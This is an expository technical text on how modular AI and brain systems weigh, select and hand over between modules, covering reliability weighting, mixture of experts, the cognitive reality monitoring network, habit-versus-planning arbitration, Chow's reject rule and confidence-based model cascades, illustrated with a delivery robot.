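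An internal signal can also help because the available outside judge is slow or inaccurate. A small probe can read hidden states that the model has already computed, while an outside model has to process the question and answer again. Song and colleagues' definition accounts for this by comparing methods that use the same amount of computation. An engineer can test whether the benefit comes from privileged access by fitting the same kind of probe to another model's hidden states and comparing the two probes on the same answers. If they do equally well, the engineer can choose the one that needs less computation.

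## How higher modules weight and select lower ones

A higher module that has estimates of how reliable the lower modules are can either average their outputs, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, or use only one module's output. Averaging is suitable when all the modules are roughly right but noisy, while selection is better when each module works only in certain situations, such as a camera that needs good light.

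### Weighting by reliability

Suppose the delivery robot's range sensor reads 10 metres to an obstacle and its camera module estimates 14 metres. In earlier measurements, the range sensor's errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre and the camera module's had one of 2 metres. If the errors average zero and are independent, the most accurate weighted average uses weights proportional to one over the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation σ:

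wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²)

The value of 1/σ² is 1 for the range sensor and 0.25 for the camera module, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the combined estimate is 10.8 metres. Its standard deviation is 1/√1.25, or 0.89 metres. The less reliable module still helps because its errors partly cancel the other's.

The gain over the range sensor alone is small, and the loss can be large if an estimate of reliability is out of date. If dust has raised the range sensor's true standard deviation to 4 metres, the old weights give a combined standard deviation of √(0.8² × 4² + 0.2² × 2²), or about 3.2 metres, which is worse than the camera's 2 metres alone. A higher module that updated its estimate to account for the dust would reverse the weights to 0.2 and 0.8 and get about 1.8 metres.

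The best weights also depend on whether the sensors' errors are independent. If both sensors sit on a pole that tilts when the robot brakes, their errors tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give a standard deviation of 1.06 metres, slightly worse than the range sensor alone. The best weights are then exactly 1 and 0, so the higher module should ignore the camera even though the camera is working properly.

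The formula's standard deviation also doesn't depend on how much the two readings differ. At a glass door 10 metres away, the laser might measure 40 metres to the far wall. The weighted average of 40 and 10 is 34 metres, and the formula still gives it a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. If both modules' standard deviations were right, the readings would typically differ by about 2 metres, not 30. A gap this large means at least one module has failed in a way its usual error doesn't cover, and the robot should select a module instead of averaging.

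### The mixture of experts

The output of a mixture of experts is a weighted sum, with weights from the gating network, or gate:

ŷ = Σₘ pₘ ŷₘ

Here ŷₘ is the output of expert m and pₘ is the weight that the gate gives it. The weights add up to 1. During training, the correct answer is available, so the system can also work out afterwards which expert deserved the weight. In a common version, each expert's responsibility is

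rₘ = pₘ exp(−eₘ²/σ²) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

where eₘ is the expert's error and σ² sets how sharply the responsibilities favour the expert with the smallest error. If the right answer is 10, two experts output 10.5 and 11.5, the gate weighted them equally and σ² is 1, the responsibilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training moves the gate's weights towards these values, and each expert learns in proportion to its responsibility. In use there is no correct answer to compare with, so the gate has to predict from the input alone which expert will do well.

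Gates don't always learn a useful division of labour. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) studied this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* using artificial tasks with a known ideal division. Each example had a marker for its rule. For instance, the inputs 1 and 2 should give 3 if the marker stands for addition and 2 if it stands for multiplication. The number of rules ranged from 2 to 32, and each modular system had as many modules as rules, so ideally each module would handle one rule.

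They trained about 20,000 networks of four types:

- a single large network
- a modular system in which each module produced an answer and a confidence score, and the scores determined the weights
- a modular system whose gate received only the rule marker
- a modular system in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule

The systems with assigned modules did best in most comparisons. Those that learned their own weights usually beat the single network, but often only slightly. Correct specialisation helped most when there were many rules, but the learned weights were also furthest from it in those cases.

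One problem was collapse, in which the system hardly uses some of its modules. Mittal and colleagues measured this for the least-used module:

collapse = 1 − R × (share of use of the least-used module)

Collapse is 0 when all modules have equal shares. If four modules have shares of 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0.5, the third is idle, the fourth probably covers two rules, and collapse is 1. Several modules also split single rules between them. Both problems became worse as the number of rules grew. Giving the gate only the rule marker reduced both a little, so irrelevant inputs were only part of the cause.

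Mittal and colleagues suggest adding load balancing, a training penalty for using modules unevenly. This may not be enough, because in their own comparison a gate that picked modules at random avoided collapse by using them all equally, but had no specialisation. The experiments show that confidence scores trained only to improve the final answer can be a poor basis for choosing among modules. They used small networks with largely untuned training settings, so they don't show how well the gates in today's large language models specialise.

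### MOSAIC

MOSAIC, Daniel Wolpert and Mitsuo Kawato's 1998 model of how the brain controls movement, selects modules by how well they predict. Each module pairs an inverse model, which computes the command that should produce a desired movement, with a forward model, which predicts what a command will do. The module whose forward model predicts best gets the most responsibility, so its inverse model has the most influence on the next command.

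For example, the delivery robot could have one module for driving empty and one for driving with a heavy parcel. After a motor command, the first module's forward model predicts a speed of 1.0 metres per second and the second's predicts 0.7. The wheel sensors then measure 0.72. The squared errors are 0.0784 and 0.0004, so with σ² = 0.04 and equal starting weights, the responsibilities are 0.12 and 0.88. The robot then relies mostly on the heavy-load controller, without weighing the parcel.

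Unlike the mixture of experts, MOSAIC doesn't need anyone to supply the right command, because the movement shows which module's prediction was best. But the robot has to move before it can compare the predictions, which may be too late to prevent a fall if the wrong module is in control near a staircase.

Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, argue that neither the mixture of experts nor MOSAIC works well in a deep hierarchy. The mixture of experts compares each module's output with a correct answer, and MOSAIC compares each prediction with the state of the world. But a module several levels above the sensors may represent something abstract that can't be measured directly, such as "this corridor leads to the loading bay". Kawato and Cortese therefore propose a signal that each module can compute from its own contents.

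### The cognitive reality monitoring network

Kawato and Cortese place the higher module of their model, the cognitive reality monitoring network, in the prefrontal cortex. Each lower module contains an inverse model and a generative model. In vision, the inverse model infers an abstract description, such as "a clear corridor, lit from above", from raw image data. The generative model does the reverse, producing the data that a description implies.

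At each level, one model supplies a bottom-up estimate x and the other a top-down estimate x̂ of the same thing. The distance between them is the mismatch:

mismatch = ‖x − x̂‖

For movement, the inverse model turns a desired state into a command, and the forward model predicts the resulting state. The mismatch is the distance between the desired and predicted states. The command from a higher level is the desired state for the level below. On the robot, a high-level command to reach the next door would become the goal of a lower module that computes wheel speeds.

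A large mismatch can have three causes: an inaccurate generative model, an inaccurate inverse model, or a module that does not apply to the situation. Kawato and Cortese illustrate the third with an animal that has to tell prey from predators by smell in total darkness. Its visual modules would have large mismatches even if they worked well in daylight.

The model adds a second error, the reward prediction error δ, which is the difference between the reward that a module's representation led the system to expect and the reward it got. A module can represent the world consistently and still be useless for the task. For example, a detailed account of the wallpaper won't help the robot deliver parcels. The two errors together make up what Kawato and Cortese call the cognitive prediction error, e:

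e² = ‖x − x̂‖² + wδ²

The constant w sets how much the reward error counts. A softmax, the same function that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, then converts the errors of all modules into likelihoods that add up to 1:

Lᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

At low and middle levels of the hierarchy, a module's responsibility λ equals L. At high levels, the model multiplies L by a prior λ̂, which predicts the responsibility from abstract information alone. The prior can start out equal for all modules, and it then learns from the responsibilities the system later computes. With experience, the higher module can predict from a bright floor that the camera will do badly, before there is any mismatch to measure. The prior is much like the gate in a mixture of experts, except that it learns from the system's own error signals and needs no correct answers.

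The table follows three modules through one calculation, with w and σ² both set to 1. The microphone estimates distances from echoes.

| | Camera | Range sensor | Microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mismatch | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Squared reward prediction error | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Combined squared error, e² | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Likelihood, L | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Prior, λ̂ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
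| Responsibility, λ | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

The responsibilities in the last row are the products of L and λ̂, rescaled to add up to 1 apart from rounding. The published formula leaves out the rescaling, but the next step needs it. That step is to compute the entropy of the responsibilities:

S = −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The entropy in the example is 0.47, and the maximum for three modules is ln 3, or 1.10. According to Kawato and Cortese, low entropy means that the system has found a suitable module, and high entropy means that no module suits the situation. They also propose that entropy determines whether a person is conscious of what a module represents.

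### Why the mismatch needs no teacher

If a generative model and an inverse model are both accurate and apply to the situation, running one after the other should return the original input. For example, going from an image to a description and back should give roughly the same image. Each module can check this at its own level, without needing a correct answer from outside or waiting for signals to travel down to the sensors and back.

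Kawato and Cortese contrast this with a proposal based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman suggested that the prefrontal cortex works like a discriminator, separating activity caused by the outside world from activity the brain generates. But a discriminator has to learn from examples labelled as real or artificial. Kawato and Cortese object that assuming such labels in a brain is close to assuming a little person inside who already knows the answer.

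The mismatch avoids this problem, but it measures only whether a module's two models agree. It could be low even for the poster that the camera module always mistakes for an open doorway. The inverse model infers "open doorway" from the image, the generative model produces an image of an open doorway, and the two images are nearly the same. A pair of models that only copied their input up and down would have no mismatch on any image. The reward prediction error could expose the mistake about the poster, but only after the robot had driven into the wall. Local mismatch can therefore replace a teacher for detecting inconsistency between the two models, but not for detecting an error they consistently share.

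### The experiment behind the model

The reward term came from an experiment on how people learn from few examples. Kawato and Cortese point out that even a small region of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, has about a billion adjustable connections. If learning needed one example per connection, and one arrived every second, it would take more than 30 years. Yet people often learn new tasks in a few hundred attempts. The brain may do this by quickly finding the few modules that matter and learning only with those.

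Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, designed a task in which the relevant information was hidden in the participants' brain activity. They scanned 18 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. A classifier sorted each person's brain activity during a blank interval into one of two states, using activity in the visual cortex for half of the participants and in the prefrontal cortex for the other half.

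The participants then watched moving dots, judged whether the dots were moving left or right, rated their confidence in that judgment, and gambled on option A or B. In the first two sessions the dots moved at random. One option paid 30 yen with a probability of 0.8 and the other with 0.2. Which option was better depended on the state the classifier had detected, but nobody told the participants this.

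Participants chose the better option 52.4% of the time in the first session, which could have been chance, and 53.9% in the second, which was significantly above 50%. In a third session, the dots increasingly moved in the direction that matched the hidden state. Most participants worked out the rule, and the rate rose to 71%.

People whose confidence had tracked their accuracy more closely in a test a week earlier performed better at the start of the gambling task, with a correlation of 0.56. From the second session on, when people were more confident, they chose the better option more often and had smaller reward prediction errors. The researchers also decoded confidence from the prefrontal cortex and the size of reward prediction errors from the basal ganglia, deep brain structures important for learning from reward. The link between these two signals grew stronger from session to session.

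The effect before the rule became visible was small, though Kawato and Cortese treat the experiment as clear evidence that people can learn very large problems from few examples. Choosing the better option 53.9% of the time raises the chance of a reward from 50% to about 52%. The improvement between the first two sessions was not significant. A simple strategy of repeating a choice after a reward and switching after a loss could explain the results of the first session, but not the second.

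The experiment doesn't show that confidence helped people learn, either. Cortese and colleagues didn't manipulate confidence, and they acknowledge that it might merely reflect how well the search for the hidden state was going. That explanation is somewhat less likely because the test of metacognitive ability came before the learning, and a reward on one trial didn't raise confidence on the next. But the experiment didn't measure the paired models, the softmax or the entropy, so neither result bears on them.

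Three years later, in *The cognitive reality monitoring network and theories of consciousness*, Cortese and Kawato (2024) wrote that researchers still had to investigate cognitive prediction errors and responsibility signals. They noted that nobody knows where one brain module ends and the next begins, and that researchers generally can't observe the paired models directly. Their testable prediction is that people should be able to judge their confidence in several decisions at once as quickly and accurately as in one, since each module has its own responsibility signal.

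### What the entropy measures

Under the formulas, a large mismatch doesn't necessarily lead to high entropy, although Cortese and Kawato state that it does, by making the responsibilities small. If it did, the robot could use high entropy as a signal to stop or pass the case on when no module fitted. A short calculation, which is not from either of their papers, shows the problem using three modules, σ² = 1 and no prior.

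Suppose three modules have squared errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so that all of them fit well. Their responsibilities are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, and the entropy is 1.07, close to the maximum of 1.10. Under the proposed reading, this means that no module is suitable. If the squared errors are instead 10, 14 and 15, all three modules fit badly, but the responsibilities are 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, and the entropy is 0.13. The first module appears to be a clear winner, although its squared error is 100 times that of the best module in the first case.

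The reason is that softmax drops whatever the errors have in common. Adding the same amount c to every squared error multiplies each term by the same factor:

exp(−(eᵢ² + c)/σ²) = exp(−c/σ²) × exp(−eᵢ²/σ²)

Adding the same constant c to every module's squared error doesn't change the responsibilities, because the factor exp(−c/σ²) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. Squared errors of 10, 14 and 15 therefore give the same responsibilities as 0, 4 and 5. The entropy of the responsibilities depends on how much the errors differ, not on how large they are. It is high when all modules are about equally bad, as Cortese and Kawato expect, but also when all are about equally good.

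A classifier with no class for dogs has the same problem with the dog in the corridor. This doesn't affect the choice among the available modules, since the least bad one is still the best choice, but it matters when a system also uses the result to judge whether that module is good enough.

Changing σ² doesn't help. With σ² = 10, the three bad modules have an entropy of 1.07, which is now high enough to suggest a problem, but the entropy for the three good modules rises to almost exactly 1.10. The learned prior doesn't help either, because it learns from the responsibilities, which no longer contain the shared part of the errors.

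A repair has to keep the size of the errors. The simplest is to compare the smallest squared error with a limit before applying the softmax. Another is to add a "none of these" option with a fixed squared error, for example 3. Its share is

none = exp(−3/σ²) / (exp(−3/σ²) + Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²))

The table compares this share with the original entropy in four cases, again with σ² = 1.

| Squared errors | Situation | Entropy | "None of these" |
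|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 | All fit well | 1.07 | 2% |
| 0.1, 4.1, 5.1 | One fits well | 0.13 | 5% |
| 10, 10.4, 10.5 | All fit about equally badly | 1.07 | 99.8% |
| 10, 14, 15 | All fit badly, one less so | 0.13 | 99.9% |

A higher module needs both the entropy and the share for "none of these". Entropy distinguishes the rows with similar errors from the rows with one clear leader, which helps the higher module decide whether to average or select. The share for "none of these" shows whether the modules fit, and so helps it decide whether to use any of them. It should leave "none of these" out when computing the entropy, because that option would count as a clear winner in the last two rows and make the entropy very low.

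The limit of 3 is arbitrary here. An engineer would have to set it by using cases with known outcomes to find the error size above which modules usually fail. The repair also can't detect the poster, because the mismatch there is small.

### Habits and plans in the brain

Reliability-based selection in the brain has better evidence than the particular signals that Kawato and Cortese propose. Much of this evidence concerns two ways of choosing actions, model-based and model-free control. Model-based control works out the consequences of each action step by step. Model-free control, which resembles habit, stores a single value for each action from past experience. It needs less computation, but the stored value doesn't change when the outcome becomes less desirable.

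Experiments on rats can distinguish habits from actions chosen for their consequences. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rat still presses the lever when no food is delivered. After moderate training, rats press much less, as they would if they were working out the consequences. After long training, they keep pressing. Damage to one part of the striatum, in the basal ganglia, prevents this habit from forming. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats keep pressing.

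Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain has separate systems for planning and habit and uses whichever is more certain. In their model, each system estimates the probability that an action will lead to a reward, and the variance of that estimate. The estimate with the lower variance becomes the action's value. If planning estimates the probability at 0.7 with a variance of 0.03, and habit estimates it at 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, the value is 0.9. They note that the brain could instead average the two estimates, weighted by certainty. With the formula for the robot's sensors, that average would be 0.85.

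The variance here covers only epistemic uncertainty, so it is 0 if a system knows that a lever pays off exactly half the time.

In the model, planning makes better use of scarce experience because a single observation immediately affects the estimates for every action that leads to it. Its estimates therefore have lower variance early in training. But each step of planning adds some error that more training doesn't remove, so for actions several steps from the reward, habit's estimates eventually become more certain and habit takes over.

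The model also accounts for two exceptions. Fetching food from the tray is only one step from the reward, so planning still controls it even after long training. When rats learn two actions for two kinds of food, they have less experience with each one, which also favours planning. In both cases rats remain sensitive to the change in the food's value, though Daw and colleagues describe the evidence for the first as less persuasive. They aimed to reproduce the pattern of results, not the exact rates of pressing. Their rule is relative, like the softmax, so it would follow the more certain system even if both were very uncertain.

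### Evidence for an arbitrator

Computing these variances exactly takes a lot of work, which would defeat the purpose of having a cheap habit system. A simpler method is to judge each system by its recent prediction errors, which it computes for learning anyway. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, a study from 2024, describes a model of this kind, in which the compulsivity study uses a separate error for each system. For planning, it is the error in predicting which situation comes next. For habit, it is the reward prediction error, which *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* gives as

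error = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the outcome just received, Q(s, a) is the stored value of the last action in its situation, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the next one. If r is 0, the stored value is 0.5 and the next action's value is 0.8, the error is 0.3. A running average of the size of these errors gives a rough measure of unreliability. If the average is 0.2 and each new error has a weight of one tenth, an error of 1.0 raises it to 0.28.

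In 2014, Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty looked for brain activity that matched this kind of arbitration. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* reports that they found it in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. These areas appeared to weigh the reliability of each system's predictions and allocate control accordingly. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) also reports reliability signals in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex.

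Scans show only that activity correlates with reliability, so researchers also tried changing the activity. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports applying weak electric currents over part of the left prefrontal cortex where earlier work had found reliability signals. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted the balance between planning and habit in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the region influences which system is in control, but not proof that it computes reliability.

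Where the brain arbitrates between sources of information seems to depend partly on what those sources are. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* studied people who could rely on their own experience or on an adviser. The arbitration signal again involved the lateral prefrontal cortex, but some areas were more active when people relied on themselves and others when they relied on the adviser.

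Experiments on monkeys have compared damage to a learning system with damage to the process that chooses between systems. Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, analysed how monkeys chose between two pictures on a screen. In some blocks of trials, one picture was more likely to bring a reward, wherever it appeared. In other blocks, choosing one side of the screen was more likely to bring a reward, whichever picture was there. The monkeys had to work out which kind of block they were in, and the better and worse options switched partway through.

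Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum, which is important for learning the value of pictures, chose the better option about 21 percentage points less often than healthy monkeys in the picture blocks, but about as often in the side blocks. Monkeys with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, did worse in both, by about 10 and 7 points. Damage to one learning system should mainly affect the blocks that need it, while damage to the selection between systems should affect both kinds of block.

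Woo and colleagues fitted the monkeys' choices with models that adjusted the weight of each learning system from trial to trial according to its reliability. They concluded that the amygdala influences the initial balance between the two systems and helps shift it towards the one that suits the current block. The groups were small, with four monkeys that had amygdala damage and three that had ventral striatum damage. The difference between these two groups in the side blocks was not significant. The evidence that the amygdala takes part in selection therefore depends on the fitted models as well as on the monkeys' scores.

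## When a lower module should hand over or stop

Weighting and selection are easiest when several modules have already processed the same input. Running all of them on every input can be slow or expensive, especially if one is a large model on a distant server. A cascade saves computation by passing a case to another module or a person only when the first module's confidence falls below a threshold. A similar confidence estimate can control how long a single network keeps working on an input.

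### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold when the only alternative to answering is to reject the case. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs c and a right answer costs nothing. If the module is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Rejecting is cheaper when

1 − p > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c

Suppose the delivery robot's loss is 1 for hitting an obstacle and 0.05 for stopping to call someone. It should then drive on after the output "clear" only if confidence in that output is at least 0.95.

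If an error carries a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1 − c/L. A false "blocked" only sends the robot on a detour, which might carry a loss of 0.1, so the threshold for "blocked" is 1 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The camera module has only two possible outputs, so its confidence in the one it chooses is never below 0.5, and the robot should never call anyone about a "blocked" output.

Chow's threshold, like any threshold fixed in advance, depends on calibration. If an engineer instead fixes the share of cases to reject, such as the least confident 5%, the module needs only good discrimination.

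### Handing over to another module

Another module can also be wrong, so its chance of success matters as much as the current module's. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best rule compares the two:

hand over when p₂ − p₁ > c

Here p₁ is the probability that the current module is right on this input, p₂ is the probability that the next module would be right, and c is the penalty for handing over. If the next module is always right, p₂ is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

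Suppose the robot can send an image to a large vision model on the company's server, with a penalty of 0.10 for the delay. On a dark, blurred image, the camera module is right with probability 0.55 and the server model with probability 0.60. On an image of an oddly shaped cart, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.95. The table shows the expected number of right answers minus the penalty for any handover.

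| Images sent to the server | Dark image | Cart image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Dark image only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Cart image only | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.40 |

Sending only the cart image is best because the server model adds 0.25 there and only 0.05 on the dark image. No threshold on the camera module's confidence can produce this choice. A threshold between 0.55 and 0.70 sends only the dark image, which is worse than sending nothing, and a higher threshold sends both. The camera module's confidence is perfectly calibrated in this example, so better calibration would not help.

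A threshold does as well as the full rule if ranking inputs by p₁ puts them in the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂. This happens, for example, when the next module is equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that thresholds were highly competitive on many ordinary classification tasks, and identified three situations in which they do badly:

- The next module is a specialist. If the server model knows only loading bays, the robot gains nothing by sending it a dark corridor.
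- Some of the labels used for marking are random. Both modules then score at chance on those cases, and handing them over wastes money.
- The inputs have changed since training, so confidence no longer matches accuracy.

The full rule is hard to apply because p₂ is unknown until the next module has run, and by then the system has already used the extra computation. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore ran both models on a set of cases with known answers and trained a small predictor of the difference in their success. The predictor did better than a plain threshold in all three situations.

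### Handover and the quality of confidence

Handing cases to a more accurate model tends to raise accuracy, even if the system picks the cases at random. A useful test of a confidence signal is therefore whether using it to pick cases raises accuracy more than picking the same number at random.

In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) ran this test on situations from the computer game Doom. The fast models were decision models, a type released in September 2026 that chooses from a list of options in a single pass. They answered 600 questions about what to do next, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and the correct answers came from a rule-based program. The least confident 30% of each fast model's decisions went to Qwen3.6-35B, a slower model that writes out its reasoning and had an accuracy of 0.69 on its own.

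| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy with handover | Gain over random handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The least accurate fast model in the table produced the best combined system, because its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. Across nine fast models, each tested with the options in fixed and shuffled order, the rank correlation between AUROC and the gain over random handover was 0.87. The 18 results are not independent, since each model appears twice.

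The +0.15 is also somewhat inflated, because Bailo picked the best model and the 30% rate using the same questions that measured the gain. When these choices were made on half of the games and tested on the other half, the gain over random handover was 0.13. The combination was then 0.05 more accurate than the better model alone, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.11, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that handover is more accurate than using the better model. The benefit of handover was that it reached about the slow model's accuracy with less than half of the calls.

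The base version of Laya was right in 98% of fights but never when the right choice was to leave through the exit. Its confidence was high in the fights and low at the exits. Among situations of the same kind, its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. Confidence was enough for good handovers only because accuracy differed so much between kinds of situation.

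These results also assume that the slow model has unlimited time. It wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision, while the game required a decision every half second. In live games, Bailo therefore called it only when the fast model seemed unsure or stuck, and let its plan run for several seconds. The agent did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games. On its own, the base version of Laya stood still for entire games, but it visited an average of 66 map squares when the slow model could intervene. A fixed command to explore, triggered in the same way, raised the average to 81. The agent died more often with the fixed command, 3.7 times per game against 0.7, but each figure comes from only three games. Much of the improvement in movement came from interrupting the fast model, regardless of which command replaced its own.

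### Comparison with question difficulty

If a confidence signal only separates easy kinds of question from hard ones, a system might be able to do the same from the question alone. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) note in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* that studies of handover had compared confidence with random choice and with other signals but, to their knowledge, never with the difficulty of the question.

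A simple form of semantic entropy, based on ten answers from a small model, detected the model's errors on artificial arithmetic problems with an AUROC of 0.830. This at first looked like a success, but scoring each problem by its number of digits and operations, which a line of code can count, gave 0.839. In a repeat, semantic entropy scored 0.867 and the count scored 0.830. The differences were within the variation between runs, so sampling ten answers gave no reliable improvement over counting digits and operations.

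On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the same signal passed the test. With Gemma 3 models of 1 and 12 billion parameters and 250 problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.649 for difficulty. Semantic entropy did better even though difficulty was measured by counting the calculation steps in the reference solution, which a working system would not have.

A signal that predicts the small model's errors doesn't necessarily predict when handing over will help. Handover helps most on problems of medium difficulty, where the small model fails and the large one succeeds, because both models are right on easy problems and wrong on very hard ones. When Pishehvar and colleagues measured how well the signals identified the problems where handover helps, the score for semantic entropy fell to 0.734 and the score for difficulty fell to 0.522, which is close to chance.

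Even so, the handovers worked. The small model alone solved 37.2% of the problems and the large one 48.4%. When the small model handed over the 56% of problems with the highest semantic entropy, the two together solved 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random handover. The combination beat the large model because the small one solved some problems that the large one got wrong. With perfect handovers, the two models would have solved 57.2%.

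But this was more expensive than using the large model for everything. If an answer from the large model costs as much as g answers from the small one, a system that draws k answers for every question and hands over a share r has an average cost of

k + r × g

g was about 12, based on parameter counts. With ten answers and a handover rate of 0.56, the system used 10 + 0.56 × 12, or 16.7, units of compute, against 12 for the large model alone. With five answers, some settings used between 9.8 and 11.6 units and were at least as accurate as the large model. Counting only the calls to the large model would miss this difference.

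### More than two levels

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested whether a longer chain of models helps more than a single handover, using eight language models, nine confidence scores and five sets of questions on maths, general knowledge and programming. For each budget, Bouchard searched for the best models and thresholds on half of the questions, then tested them on the other half.

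Chains of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models brought no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest average gain was 0.43 points. Longer chains have more thresholds to fit, so some of the choices were probably overfitted to the first half of the questions, but this was not the main reason the gains were so small. Even when Bouchard chose and tested on the same questions, a third model never added more than 0.9 points at any budget.

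A formula from the same paper helps explain why. For two models, the gain over random handover, averaged over all handover rates, is

average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies of the first and second models. A₁ is the AUROC of the first model's confidence for its own answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of that same confidence for the second model's answers. A high A₂ is bad because it means the first model is unsure mainly about questions the second model also gets wrong.

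Suppose the first model is right on 60% of questions, the second is right on 80%, and A₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence is unrelated to the second model's success, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 points. If its confidence predicts the second model's success as well as it predicts its own, A₂ is 0.8 and the gain falls to 7.2 − 4.8 = 2.4 points, even though the first model detects its own errors equally well in both cases.

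Bouchard checked this with simulated confidence scores that had an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five sets. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model, even though the AUROC was the same. Real confidence scores had AUROCs of about 0.63 to 0.80 and probably reflect a good deal of this shared difficulty.

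A chain can also run from a strong model to weaker ones, because a model that is less accurate overall can still do better on the cases where the stronger one is least confident. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, put the most accurate of three decision models first and sent its least confident cases to the other two. Accuracy, averaged over responses with and without hallucinations, rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points over the best single model on three of five types of hallucination. These gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 36 settings and reported its results on the same items.

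### When the data change

A confidence threshold that works on familiar inputs may fail when those inputs deteriorate. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) combined a small image classifier with a larger one and kept the threshold at 0.7 throughout. On clean photographs in ten classes, the combination was right 92.2% of the time and the large model alone 94.1%. The combination used about 60% of the energy the large model used alone.

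Mitra and colleagues then added noise, blur, snow and other disturbances. They scored the handovers by dividing the gain over random handover by the gain that ideal handovers would have brought, so 0 means no better than random and 1 means ideal. Under noise, this score fell from 0.686 to 0.35. The large classifier was still 84% accurate at the mildest level of noise, compared with 67% for the small one, but the small classifier's confidence had become a poor guide to when to hand over. The researchers estimate that better handovers would have raised the combination's accuracy by about 19 points.

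Severe noise reduced both classifiers' accuracy to below 10% on photographs in 100 classes, so no handover rule could have helped. An engineer can replace a bad confidence signal, but when both models fail, the system has to stop or call someone.

Gradual deterioration of the images caused a third problem. In sequences of 30 frames that slowly got worse, accuracy in the ten-class test fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The share of images handed over also fell, from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, when it should have risen. The outputs changed less from frame to frame, which made the system look steadier. Dust building up on the robot's lens could have the same effect. An engineer could detect the problem by checking a small random sample of accepted outputs, since judging by the handover rate alone, the camera module would seem to be improving.

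### Signals from inside the fast model

Confidence based on output probabilities shows how close a model came to choosing another answer, but not why. In *EpiArb*, Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) looked for a better handover signal inside a decision model called Clef-flash. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that gather relevant parts of a text, collect evidence for each possible answer separately. Later layers merge this evidence and add the model's general expectation about which answer is usual. The merged result may not reflect a short but decisive clause, such as one stating that a user's credentials have been revoked.

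EpiArb measures the conflict between the model's answer and the one a few selected heads favour. On 481 computer-generated questions, many about security rules and calculations, the two answers differed on only 3 of the 413 questions the model got right. The heads favoured the correct option on 21 of the 68 it got wrong, including 15 of the 23 about security rules.

Clef-flash got 85.9% of these questions right on its own, and a slower reasoning model with 35 billion parameters got 98.5%. The system could hand over 20% of the questions to the slower model. Choosing them by the margin, the gap between the scores of the model's two top answers, gave 95.8% accuracy. EpiArb reached 98.3%, partly because it also replaced some answers directly with the option the heads favoured, without a handover. On the first 240 questions, choosing handovers by the conflict raised accuracy from 95.4% to 97.1%,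 and the replacements raised it to 98.3%.

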